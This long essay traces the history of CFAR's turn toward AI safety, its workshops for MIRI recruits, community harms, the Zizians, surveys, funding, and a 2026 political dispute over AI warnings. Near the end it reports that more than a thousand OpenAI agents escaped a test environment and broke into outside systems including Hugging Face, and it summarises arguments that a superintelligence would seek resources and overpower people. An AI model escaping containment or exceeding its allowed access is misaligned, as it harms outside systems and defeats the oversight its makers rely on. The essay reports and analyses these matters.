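The ordinary workshops would continue, and Salamon expected staff to spend about as much time developing them as before. She valued a community of people who cared about rationality for many different reasons, and CFAR also needed the income from fees. Some experimental workshops would have no deliberate connection to AI. In her post, "we believe" meant only that the organisation would act as if something were true, so staff could believe whatever they liked.

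Many readers nevertheless took the title to mean "CFAR's new focus: AI safety", and one noticed the "and" only when somebody else pointed it out. That evening, after talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon had added a note to reassure people that CFAR still needed an art of rationality. But the note began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety", which made the title easier to misread. One reader would have been much happier with an organisation that promoted good reasoning on important questions and had a project on AI than with one whose aim was AI safety, even if both did the same things for now. Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and deleted the note.

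Less than two weeks later, Zolayvar (2016) wrote in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* that CFAR had partly turned to AI safety. Salamon replied that she wanted a button marked "wrong question". She wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and that she hadn't figured out how to say this clearly.

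The phrase sounds contradictory, but Yudkowsky had argued something similar in 2009, when he noticed that people who cared only about the final goal made poor volunteers. Someone who follows the question of how minds go wrong wherever it leads may discover things that a recruiter for AI research would never look for. If so, CFAR could help most with AI by often not thinking about it, though outsiders would then have trouble telling it from an organisation that was hiding its purpose.

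CFAR also published a formal mission statement. Commenters on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* found the statement heavy with jargon, and one warned that newcomers would encounter "existential risk" and "AI safety" without an explanation. Salamon had said in her announcement that CFAR needed to become intelligible.

### The case for staying neutral

The most thorough critic was a lawyer who worked on homelessness, had attended a minicamp in 2011 and gave CFAR modest sums. In the comments on Salamon's 12 December follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, the lawyer argued that neutrality protected CFAR's methods of reasoning. If CFAR officially held that AI was the most important cause, and its staff spent nearly all their time with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover, promote and discuss only methods that supported that belief. Students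 would then learn the tools best suited to worrying about AI, which might not be the best tools overall.

This could happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an instructor has time for only one of two exercises. The first teaches people to multiply the probabilities of every step in a long prediction, which often makes a disaster look less likely. The second teaches them to multiply a small probability by the number of lives at stake, which makes the same disaster look more urgent. Both are sound, but an instructor who expects AI to kill everyone will probably find the second more valuable, and students who learn only that one will leave with a slanted view of the risk.

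The lawyer also worried that CFAR would not notice if it was failing. Someone who has worked against nuclear proliferation for ten years without securing a single warhead knows that something is wrong, but AI safety has no such measure of progress, and laypeople have to rely on experts to judge it. If CFAR trained the best experts and they came to regard it as a source of wisdom, few people would be left who could tell CFAR it had failed.

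The lawyer thought it reasonable for CFAR to give about half of its seminars to AI researchers, but argued that moving from two such seminars a quarter to four would add little, and that the methods lost along the way might even increase AI risk. A defender of the new mission replied that when people know everyone in a group is dedicated to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on one another, which they can't do if the organisation calls itself neutral. This is a good argument for having a dedicated group, but it doesn't explain why that group should be the one that teaches reasoning.

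Some other critics told Salamon that they shared her view of AI and wanted CFAR to stay neutral for that reason, since an open focus on AI would put off the varied people it needed. One participant who had greatly enjoyed the May workshop went partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. This person was embarrassed by the association with AI safety and feared hearing "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious Less Wrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes anyone who failed to help create it. Another donor refused to give CFAR any more money, but promised to support a neutral institute more generously than before.

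### What Salamon promised, and what she admitted

In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon replied that CFAR would keep the parts of neutrality that protect students. It would try to give them all the information they would want from their own point of view, including information that CFAR considered misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers regardless of those thinkers' beliefs, and it would avoid doing anything that would work less well if students knew the reasoning behind it. She would not promise to treat every use of rationality equally, because CFAR was too small to pursue them all without doing each badly.

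The rule about openness protects well against manipulation, since a trick usually stops working when its victim understands it. But it does little to address the lawyer's worry, which was about teachers with nothing to hide. An instructor could explain exactly why the exercise on large numbers seemed more useful than the one on long predictions, and the class would still go without the second exercise. Colleagues who doubted that AI was the main problem might have noticed the gap, but the new mission gave them less reason to work at CFAR.

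Salamon also admitted that she had "goofed this up" with Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning rather than strategy, and compared herself to someone who promises a friend to finish a project by Tuesday and then doesn't. One reader of the announcement suspected that CFAR had always planned to focus on AI once it had built up a base of people who liked it. Salamon's appeals to donors show that she had AI in mind from early on. But if two of the four founders wanted something else, CFAR as a whole can't have had a single hidden plan.

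Some readers wondered whether AI experts needed CFAR, since people who have mastered a difficult subject presumably know how to think. Another reader answered with Daniel Kahneman's story about writing a textbook on judgement. His team estimated that they would finish in about two years. He then asked the member who knew most about such projects how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight. The story shows that experts can fail to apply even their own discoveries, but it is also a problem for CFAR, because these experts already knew as much about planning errors as anyone could have taught them.

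### The proposal for two organisations

To satisfy both sides, one reader suggested that a new organisation work on better thinking about AI while CFAR went on teaching everybody. Open Philanthropy had recently separated from the charity evaluator GiveWell in much the same way, and GiveWell had kept its original purpose.

Salamon found the idea interesting, but in her reply under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* she guessed that there was not enough money or "staff firepower" for a good separate rationality organisation. CFAR also wanted to keep supporting an independent community of people who cared about rationality. She said Galef's small project on double crux would be neutral on AI. The reader was not convinced, and expected that there would be enough money and staff for both organisations within a few years. The reader also thought that splitting would be easier early on, and that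 the neutral organisation should keep the name CFAR because the name would be worth more to it.

Another commenter turned the proposal into a thought experiment in which two identical teams work separately for two years, one on rationality in general and one on AI safety, and each then writes a curriculum for the other. If the general team wrote the better course for AI researchers, specialising would have been a mistake even by the standards of people who cared only about AI. Nobody ran the experiment, and CFAR remained a single organisation with both aims.

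### Workshops for programmers, and hiring for MIRI

The announcement changed less at first than its critics feared. According to a former staff member, CFAR was mostly not a route into MIRI between 2015 and 2018. The exceptions were a few programmes such as the Summer Fellows, and staff also looked out for promising people at ordinary workshops. The larger change came when MIRI needed programmers. MIRI began a new research programme in 2017, and a year later it was inviting software engineers to join and deciding to publish less of its research.

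The result was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, or AIRCS, a series of four-day workshops that CFAR ran with MIRI. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent some of its researchers. Participants learned some technical material, argued about whether AI was dangerous at all, and practised thinking about how one might give a superintelligence safe goals. Many went back to their jobs or studies for some months, let the ideas settle, and then came to another workshop.

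At the end of 2019, Salamon said that staff had spent about half of their workshop days over the previous year educating potential AI safety researchers. Ordinary workshops, reunions and other events for alumni had taken up about 30% over two years. This is close to the split the lawyer had been willing to accept.

People sometimes quote a higher figure, that CFAR in these years was about 60% a "hiring ground" for MIRI. That number was a guess by a commenter in 2021, who thought this was still the case but added "I could be wrong". Salamon replied that the description had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Her own estimate of half is a better guide to how the staff spent their time. It measures something slightly different, because some people who attended AIRCS took jobs elsewhere or in other fields.

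Salamon disliked hearing people describe AIRCS as outreach or as a way to change careers, even though it had educated a sizeable number of the people MIRI hired. She thought its main purpose was to help people keep their bearings while thinking about AI. She also defended the general workshops against effective altruists who asked why CFAR still ran them. Without them, she said, CFAR would be like a table with too few legs. It was teaching unusual mental techniques, which she called "a tricky and scary thing to do", and it needed thoughtful people from outside AI who would say when a technique seemed like a terrible idea.

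One participant, who attended as part of applying for a job at MIRI, described the experience in *AIRCS Workshop*. He told his interviewer that he was not convinced MIRI's work was important, and pointed out that MIRI got its money by persuading people that it was, which gave it a reason to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He didn't get the job. His account suggests that a sceptic could take part and speak freely, though a programme that selects future employees gives everyone there a reason to sound convinced.

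### The accounts of 2021

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published a long account of psychological harm in and around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote it after reading Zoe Curzi's description of her time at Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, whose staff had tried to improve the world by studying and altering their own minds. Taylor had suffered a psychotic episode in 2017. She said at least three other people in the circle around MIRI and CFAR had spent time in psychiatric institutions.

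Taylor connected these events to the way people around her thought about AI. Many believed that the world might end within years and that a handful of their friends might be the only ones able to prevent it. MIRI had also become secretive. Colleagues discouraged her from writing about when advanced AI might arrive, saying that open discussion could make it arrive sooner. People who believe that ordinary conversation might help to end the world have good reason to stop talking to outsiders, who are most likely to notice that something is wrong.

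Several current and former colleagues replied that Taylor's account did not match their own experience. Others objected that readers were confusing MIRI with CFAR, which was a separate organisation. This was true, but Taylor was also writing about the community around them, which both had helped to shape.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought she had left out an important cause. He blamed a circle influenced by Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, which he said encouraged people to break free of ordinary ways of thinking, sometimes with the help of psychedelic drugs. Vassar disputed this. After the two talked, Alexander added to his comment that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 but still disagreed about how it had started.

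Four hospital stays are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were in the circle. About 1% of American adults receive inpatient mental health care in a given year. Among 150 people over three years, one would expect

150 × 3 × 0.01 = 4.5

cases without any special cause. First episodes of psychosis are far rarer, at very roughly 27 a year for every 100,000 people, so the same group should have had only about 0.1 of them. A true cluster of psychoses would therefore need explaining, even if the group were several times larger. But people drew the boundary of the circle after they knew who had fallen ill, which makes any cluster look more striking than it was.

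In the same discussion, Salamon said that CFAR's staff were taking more care not to let her or anyone else speak for the others, and not to "organize people into a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe". She said more of them also worked by the hour, so that nobody felt obliged to fill time with vaguely CFAR-like activity. She was addressing the pressure to agree, which the lawyer had warned about in 2016 for other reasons.

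### The Zizians

The worst events associated with the community involve a few people whom outsiders call the Zizians, after the blogger Jack LaSota, who wrote as "Ziz". LaSota had attended CFAR workshops and later turned against CFAR and MIRI. In November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a site in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding an alumni reunion, and police arrested them.

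Investigators and reporters have linked people in or near the group to four later killings. A couple died in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022. In January 2025, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was stabbed to death shortly before he was due to testify against two people accused of attacking him in 2022. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent died in a shoot-out in Vermont. By late 2025, prosecutors had charged one person with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent, but nobody with killing the couple. They had not charged LaSota with any of the four deaths. Nobody had been convicted of any of the killings, so what the group did, and on whose initiative, remained unproven.

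### Did belief in catastrophe contribute?

Salamon provided some of the best evidence that taking the Singularity seriously can do harm. At the end of 2019, two years before Taylor wrote, she said that coming to take it seriously was typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion. She had repeatedly seen people wonder whether it was still okay to spend money on themselves, or find that their friends on the beach seemed to be making meaningless noises. Some asked whether ordinary moral rules still applied when so much was at stake. She regarded all of these as errors that people usually got over, and she suggested, partly as a joke, that CFAR call itself the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". She had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because CFAR was teaching the ideas that caused the confusion.

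The staff took precautions when discussing AI risk. The participant who failed to get a job at MIRI recalled a rule from Salamon against discussing the details with anyone who had not asked to hear them, because plenty of people panic when they really understand the risk.

The belief is clearly not enough to cause a breakdown, since many people hold it and live ordinary lives. One reader of Salamon's remarks had the impression that these confusions were less common among people who worked full-time on existential risk than among others who took it seriously. That is weak evidence, because people who broke down would probably have left such jobs. But spending the day with colleagues who share the worry and would notice if someone was in trouble may also help.

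It doesn't seem to be necessary either. Curzi described serious harm at Leverage, where the work was mainly about psychology. The same reader of Salamon's remarks knew many effective altruists who had damaged themselves when young by taking very seriously the philosopher Peter Singer, who writes about poverty and animals. These cases share an enormous obligation that most people do not recognise, and usually a small group of friends who do. AI risk creates an extreme form of that obligation. In 2025 Salamon told NBC News that the idea of AI either solving every problem or killing everybody was already part of the way towards doomsday cult dynamics.

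The connection is weaker for the Zizians. LaSota and others believed that AI might destroy the world, but they also held severe views about eating animals, a theory that the two halves of a brain can be separate people, and an interpretation of decision theory under which one should never give in to a threat. The landlord's dispute with his tenants was over rent, which has no obvious connection with superintelligence. A person who has decided that ordinary morality is trivial beside the fate of the universe may find violence easier to justify, but nobody has shown that any of the accused reasoned this way. The belief that AI might destroy the world probably added to the distress and isolation that Taylor described, but there is much less evidence that it led to the killings.

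### Why the workshops stopped

CFAR was still running ordinary workshops in late 2019, when its *December Newsletter* reported two more in Prague. A few months later, COVID-19 made it impossible to hold four-day residential workshops for thirty strangers. Someone on the EA Forum asked *How is it going with CFAR?*, and a staff member answered that they were on "sabbatical", reading, learning and considering what to do next. The staff member said they might move to online workshops or individual mentoring but had not decided.

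The pause lasted about five years, longer than the pandemic can explain. By 2021 people could meet again, but MIRI had ended the research programmes it had been hiring for and no longer needed AIRCS. Salamon gave this as the main reason the AI workshops did not resume after vaccines arrived. CFAR still wanted to run something similar if other groups would pay the expenses and lend researchers.

She was also less sure what CFAR had been doing. In 2022, she wrote that in practice she had been trying to help MIRI recruit, and only to a small extent to develop an art of human rationality. In 2016, she had hoped that rationality would be pursued for its own sake. The lawyer had predicted that a commitment to AI would distort the methods CFAR discovered, but her account suggests more simply that it left the staff with less time and attention for discovering methods.

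For a while CFAR became what its staff called a "platform". Anyone who worked there or had graduated from its instructor training could probably use its venue, some of its money and colleagues' help for a project they badly wanted to do. This suited people who had grown wary of a common mission, but Salamon conceded that it made CFAR's next steps harder to predict.

### The return in 2025

In September 2025, CFAR announced two trial workshops, one in California that November and one in Texas in January 2026. They kept roughly the old format. CFAR also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to be seen as the official home of the subject. At the end of the year it published *What's going on at CFAR?*, in which it invited readers to examine its approach closely enough to offer unsolicited advice.

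The aim Salamon described there was to help a particular approach to rationality come into existence. She thought it would develop best if staff and volunteers practised it together. She and her colleagues were each working on ideas that seemed to her to "rhyme" with one another and with the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek and the architect Christopher Alexander, who both admired order that nobody had planned from above. The new workshops pay attention to what the staff call "who-ness", which one sympathetic reader took to mean something close to taste.

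That reader, who had donated, thought the plans did not account for how people would reason from 2026 onwards. AI systems were already good at rough numerical estimates, and researchers were testing them as mediators in disagreements, much as CFAR had used double crux. The reader believed a centre for applied rationality should teach people to think with AI systems and to notice when one is reinforcing their delusions. This reason to care about AI was very different from the one that led to CFAR's founding.

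CFAR's funding is now much less certain. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $3.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000. In 2025, CFAR reported $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor. A later fundraising appeal fell short of its goal, but the donations helped pay the staff preparing new workshops. In 2026, CFAR was planning another workshop for September. It also rents out its venue at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

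In 2026 CFAR was no longer training recruits for MIRI, which had turned mainly to public communication and policy. CFAR's lessons in reasoning were no longer chiefly for people who worked on AI, but concern about AI still motivated some of their funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helped pay for them, exists largely to support work on existential risk, and much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for Estonian students to attend the early workshops.

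## What the effort produced: people, money and influence

Tallinn is one of the few donors whose money can be traced to Yudkowsky's essays, because he says that reading them got him involved. Most readers left no such account, so the best evidence about them comes from surveys the community ran on its own members. The first, in 2009, covered 166 people.

### Who read Less Wrong, and what they feared

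Scott Alexander ran the 2011 survey, which 1,090 people answered. According to *2011 Survey Results*, 302 of them had been reading since Overcoming Bias, 259 had followed a link from another blog, and 196 had come from the Harry Potter novel, then less than two years old. Another 121 had come through friends and 96 through search engines. Common Sense Atheism, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote before he became the institute's director, had sent 18 readers, the most of any blog.

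Few of these routes had anything to do with AI, and most readers did not consider AI the greatest threat to humanity. Engineered pandemics ranked first with 17.8%, followed by unfriendly AI with 16.5% and nuclear war with 13.9%. A year later, in 2012, AI had fallen to third among 1,195 people with 13.5%, behind engineered pandemics (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). The 2012 question asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, so anyone who expected AI to become dangerous only after 2100 had to choose something else.

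One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. Another replied that if 83.5% had named AI, critics would have called it groupthink. Both had a point, since the figures are poor if the site was meant to recruit people but rather good if it was meant to teach them to think for themselves, as it claimed.

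People with closer ties to the community worried more about AI. In the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, a reader gave respondents a combined score based on how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been around, and how many votes their posts had earned. Those who scored higher were more likely to name AI as the main threat, and they expected the Singularity sooner. The essays may have persuaded people, or those who already worried about AI may have kept reading while others stopped.

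By the 2020s the people answering the survey were much closer to AI:

| Survey | People | Came from the Harry Potter novel | Work or study in AI | Median year expected for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 2080 |
| 2023 | 558 | 28.5% | 15.6% | 2040 |
| 2024 | 279 | 21.9% | 15.4% | 2040 |

In 2024, 62 of 260 survey respondents said they belonged to the AI alignment community, which works on giving AI systems the right goals, and another 75 said they partly did. Much of the site was also about AI by then. When the organiser of the 2023 survey asked for the best and worst things about Less Wrong, "AI content" was a common answer to both questions. But the samples had shrunk, and AI had become an enormous industry, so a programmer was far more likely to work on AI in 2023 than in 2011, whether or not he had read Yudkowsky.

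The surveys show little sign that longer exposure made people better forecasters. In 2012, people who were about 50% sure of their guess at Thomas Bayes's year of birth were right 17% of the time, and experienced members did no better than newcomers. The organiser of the 2023 survey scored 80 people on several predictions using the Brier score, where lower is better and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The average was 0.213, and the 35 people who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. These few questions can't detect a modest improvement, though they would probably have shown a dramatic one.

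### The route through effective altruism

People also came to effective altruism through Less Wrong. The movement took its name in 2011 and later funded much of the work on AI risk. In its first large survey, in 2014, members most often said they had first heard of effective altruism through Less Wrong, friends or Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

The share of people who first heard of effective altruism through Less Wrong then fell. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford's *EA Survey 2017 Series* ranked Less Wrong second overall, after personal contact, but by 2016 it was no longer among the top five sources. In 2019, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 9.6% of 2,137 people had first heard of effective altruism through Less Wrong, the same share as for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In *EA Survey 2022*, Less Wrong was even less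 common as a source, while 22.6% named personal contact and 13.5% named 80,000 Hours.

The movement seems to have outgrown Less Wrong, one of its early sources of recruits. Those early recruits may have mattered more than their share suggests, because they could shape what later members found. In its 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities found that people who used the movement's main online forum were more likely than others to have come through Less Wrong, though partly because they had joined earlier. None of the surveys included a question about whether people would have found the movement some other way, and a future donor who misses one blog may well meet the same idea through a friend.

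### Where the money came from

The Singularity Institute took in a few hundred thousand dollars a year when Yudkowsky began the Sequences, and more than a million by the early 2010s. That fits what he claimed in 2011, that the institute had grown faster since he started teaching the basics. But the investor Peter Thiel had begun supporting the institute before the Sequences, and the Singularity Summits brought in donors who may never have read them.

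The 2012 survey shows how unevenly readers gave. The 961 people who answered the question reported giving an average of $309 a year to the institute and CFAR, so together they gave about

961 × $309 ≈ $297,000

At least three quarters of them gave nothing. The standard deviation was $3,921, about what a single gift of $120,000 would produce if everyone else gave very little ($120,000 / √961 ≈ $3,900). One person may therefore have given about 40% of the total. To raise money, the blog depended on a very few rich or unusually committed people, and it could reach them only by attracting thousands of others.

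In 2021 MIRI announced an anonymous gift worth about $15.6 million and another of about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Each gift was more than the institute had received in total during its first years.

### Three people who changed course

Tallinn had made his fortune from Skype when he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky in California, talked with him for several hours, and began giving money. He later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

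Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google. In a 2014 essay, he wrote that he had wanted to save the world since his teens, at first by redesigning how societies govern themselves. After reading Less Wrong, he decided that AI mattered more. He joined MIRI as a researcher in 2014 and became its executive director in 2015.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on Less Wrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He doubted its arguments about AI and saw little sign that people who claimed to be unusually rational had achieved anything exceptional. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the risk from advanced AI. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which has since given hundreds of millions of dollars for work on that risk.

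Of the three, Karnofsky's case is the strongest evidence of persuasion, because he had first examined the argument closely and rejected it. But he spent the intervening years among people who took the danger seriously, while AI itself advanced, and both may also have changed his mind. Soares's account is detailed and believable, but he was already looking for a way to save the world. Tallinn had money, time and a technical education. The essays reached people who were ready for them, and nobody can know what Tallinn would have done if he hadn't read them in 2009. He might have read Bostrom's book in 2014 and come to the same view five years later.

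Separating persuasion from selection requires a comparison with people who were just as likely to care about AI but did not get the essays or the workshop. The institute had 112 applicants for the 2011 minicamp and just over twenty places. Someone could look up what all the applicants do now and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. No such comparison seems to have been published, although it would take a few days' work and need the applicants' permission.

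A randomised trial would be better still. In 2019 a fund within effective altruism granted $28,000 to give copies of the Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics olympiads. If the organisers had chosen the recipients by lot, they could have followed both the winners who received the book and those who did not. Suppose that 2% of such students would work on AI risk anyway, and that the book raised this to 6%. A trial would need about 370 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ordinary readers, for whom the rates might be 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 in each. The question has stayed open because the results that matter most are rare, and the ordinary tools for measuring a course can hardly detect them.

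### Helping to create the AI companies

Some of the money and talent went to building powerful AI. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg wanted to start a company to develop machines with general abilities, an aim most investors would have dismissed. They approached Thiel around the time of that year's Singularity Summit, and he became one of the first backers of their company, DeepMind, in which Tallinn also invested. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what Google, which had bought DeepMind, might do with AI. Several OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first, and Tallinn led the company's first large investment round.

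Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The history supports much of this, and Altman saw some of it first-hand as a co-founder of OpenAI, though he was teasing a fierce critic and it suits him to credit that critic with helping to start the field.

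The counterargument is that these people needed little encouragement. Legg had worked for Ben Goertzel's AI company around 2000 and finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines for years. The technology also came mostly from elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton and others developed deep learning without help from Less Wrong, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Without the Singularity Summit, large companies would still have had the data, the chips and a commercial reason to pursue AI.

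The warnings probably led to particular companies being founded earlier, and they supplied much of the motive for founding OpenAI. They are much less likely to have sped up the science. Whether their net effect was harmful depends on what would have happened without them. Perhaps Google would have had fewer competitors and fewer safety researchers. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, remarked in 2026 that people from these communities seemed to be everywhere, both among those developing AI and among those warning about it. That is roughly what one would expect if the idea that AI could change everything spread more easily than the advice to wait.

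### Yudkowsky's verdict, and MIRI's change of plan

Yudkowsky thinks he failed to train the people he hoped for. In a June 2022 essay listing reasons to expect disaster, he said that he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health got worse, and that he was still the one writing the list. He wrote that agreeing with the list did not make a reader his equal, and that someone capable of the research would have written it without being told.

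This is a severe test, and it measures independence more than usefulness. It also assumes that his list was right. Paul Christiano, who had helped to organise the second SPARC, answered with a long list of his own, agreeing with many points and rejecting others, including much of the pessimism. By Yudkowsky's standard Christiano may not count as a success, although he had become one of the best-known researchers in the field. The field had certainly grown. The Singularity Institute had been almost alone in 2006, and Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. CFAR's workshops had supplied some of the recruits, but the surveys can't show how many would have joined the field anyway.

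Meanwhile, MIRI gave up on the plan that the recruiting was meant to support. At the end of 2020 it said the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 it announced it would concentrate on policy and public communication. It no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop developing the most advanced AI.

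Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems but do not design their goals, that a superintelligence trained this way would have goals nobody intended, and that people would lose any conflict with it. They call for an international ban on the largest training runs. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument still depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful quite suddenly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend this assumption. Hanson had made much the same objection when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008.

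In 2009 Yudkowsky wanted to teach people to reason before telling them his conclusion, but the book states that conclusion in its title. It reached some people who had never heard of the Sequences. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the book convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, that AI could threaten human survival. He also passes on Soares's account of a meeting planned with one member of Congress, where about six turned up and asked how much time was left. Neither man is a neutral observer, since Mowshowitz agrees with the book and Soares co-wrote it. Still, Casar seems to have been persuaded by the book without attending any workshops, and as a congressman he has powers that ordinary readers of Less Wrong lack.

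### What sociologists have found

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, researchers outside the movement, described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share both moral convictions and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their account, these support one another. A student learns about the problem from a forum post, gets advice from a careers adviser on how to work on it, and wins prize money for a first paper, which others in the network judge. Former students then take jobs in companies, universities and government, where they influence how people outside the network talk about AI.

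Much of this would also describe cancer research, which has its own journals, prizes and career ladders. But cancer drugs are eventually tested on patients. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to test the community's predictions, it has to rely more on its members' judgement of each other. The choice of judges is therefore important, and the study is a good reason to want more outside reviewers and funders.

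In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that machines with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew least about such ideas were generally the least worried. This may mean that the arguments persuade people who learn them, or that only worried people bother to learn them. Either way, the survey does show that many experts who dismissed the danger had never encountered the central arguments.

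### The dispute of autumn 2026

Concern about advanced AI became a national political issue in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers resigned too, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down. President Trump called the fears a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

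*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". In a memo circulating in the White House, a Trump political adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) considered these attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern.

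The memo is wrong about which movement came first. Yudkowsky had written about the danger for about a decade before effective altruism had a name, and the surveys show people moving from Less Wrong into effective altruism. Effective altruism added money, career advice and respectability to an argument that came from the Extropians' mailing list and SL4. The claim that a small circle shaped these warnings is largely true as history, but the White House identified the wrong circle.

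Others saw a conspiracy. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* (2026) accused Amodei of wanting a cartel that would shut out smaller competitors.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, gave the most detail. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week after the escape was disclosed, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. The newspaper linked the two nonprofits behind the letter to effective altruism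 through old jobs, forum accounts and donations, including grants from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

These links are mostly real and mostly public. They show that people with shared friends and funders prepared a campaign and acted quickly when an event gave them the chance, as trade unions and business lobbies do. They don't show that 1,300 employees signed for someone else's reasons. To support that charge, the newspaper would have needed to find out how many of the signatories had any connection with the network. Mowshowitz reasonably argues that it wasn't all marketing, because companies that wanted to spread alarm would not discourage their own staff from talking about it.

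A writer at Talking Points Memo took a more careful position. He finds much of what these communities believe absurd, and it bothers him that so many of the people predicting catastrophe belong to them. He mentions a report that Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London. But he adds that the movement's absurdity does not mean AI is fine.

### What the origin of a belief can show

He is right, and the rule for weighing evidence by likelihood ratios explains why. Suppose twelve employees warn that AI is dangerous, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true. If they reached their views independently, their warnings together multiply the odds of danger by

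2¹² = 4,096

If all twelve took their view from the same essays and added nothing of their own, the factor is nearer 2. If they would have believed it whatever the facts were, the factor is 1, the lowest it can be, and their warnings are not evidence. Learning that a belief has a bad source removes a reason for holding it, which returns the listener to the view he had before he heard the warnings. He would need evidence of safety to conclude that AI is safe.

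The origin of a belief therefore matters most to people who can't check the argument for it and have to trust whoever makes it. They should ask whether the group keeps members who change their minds, whether its earlier predictions came true, and what its members stand to gain. The rationalists do badly on some of these questions. Yudkowsky's early forecasts failed, and a community that forms around a fear will tend to lose people who stop feeling it. The same questions apply to the other side. Palantir sells AI systems, and Trump made his "hoax" remark to a technology conference over the phone of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips.

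The warnings also come from more than one source. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably surpass people and take control, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, both before Yudkowsky was born. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, came to fear their own field late in their careers, as the systems improved. They had encountered the older arguments by then, so their views are not wholly independent, but they did not become concerned through the movement's blog about bias.

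Coxon may have learned to worry about AI in London, but he also worked inside a company that was building it, and what he saw there did not come from the Sequences. The July break-in is better evidence. METR, one of the groups that investigated it, has ties to effective altruism, but the public does not have to rely on METR's word, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack themselves. It shows that AI agents can get out of a test and do damage their makers did not intend, which sceptics could once dismiss as a story from a mailing list. People still have to judge the argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because the attack does not settle that question.
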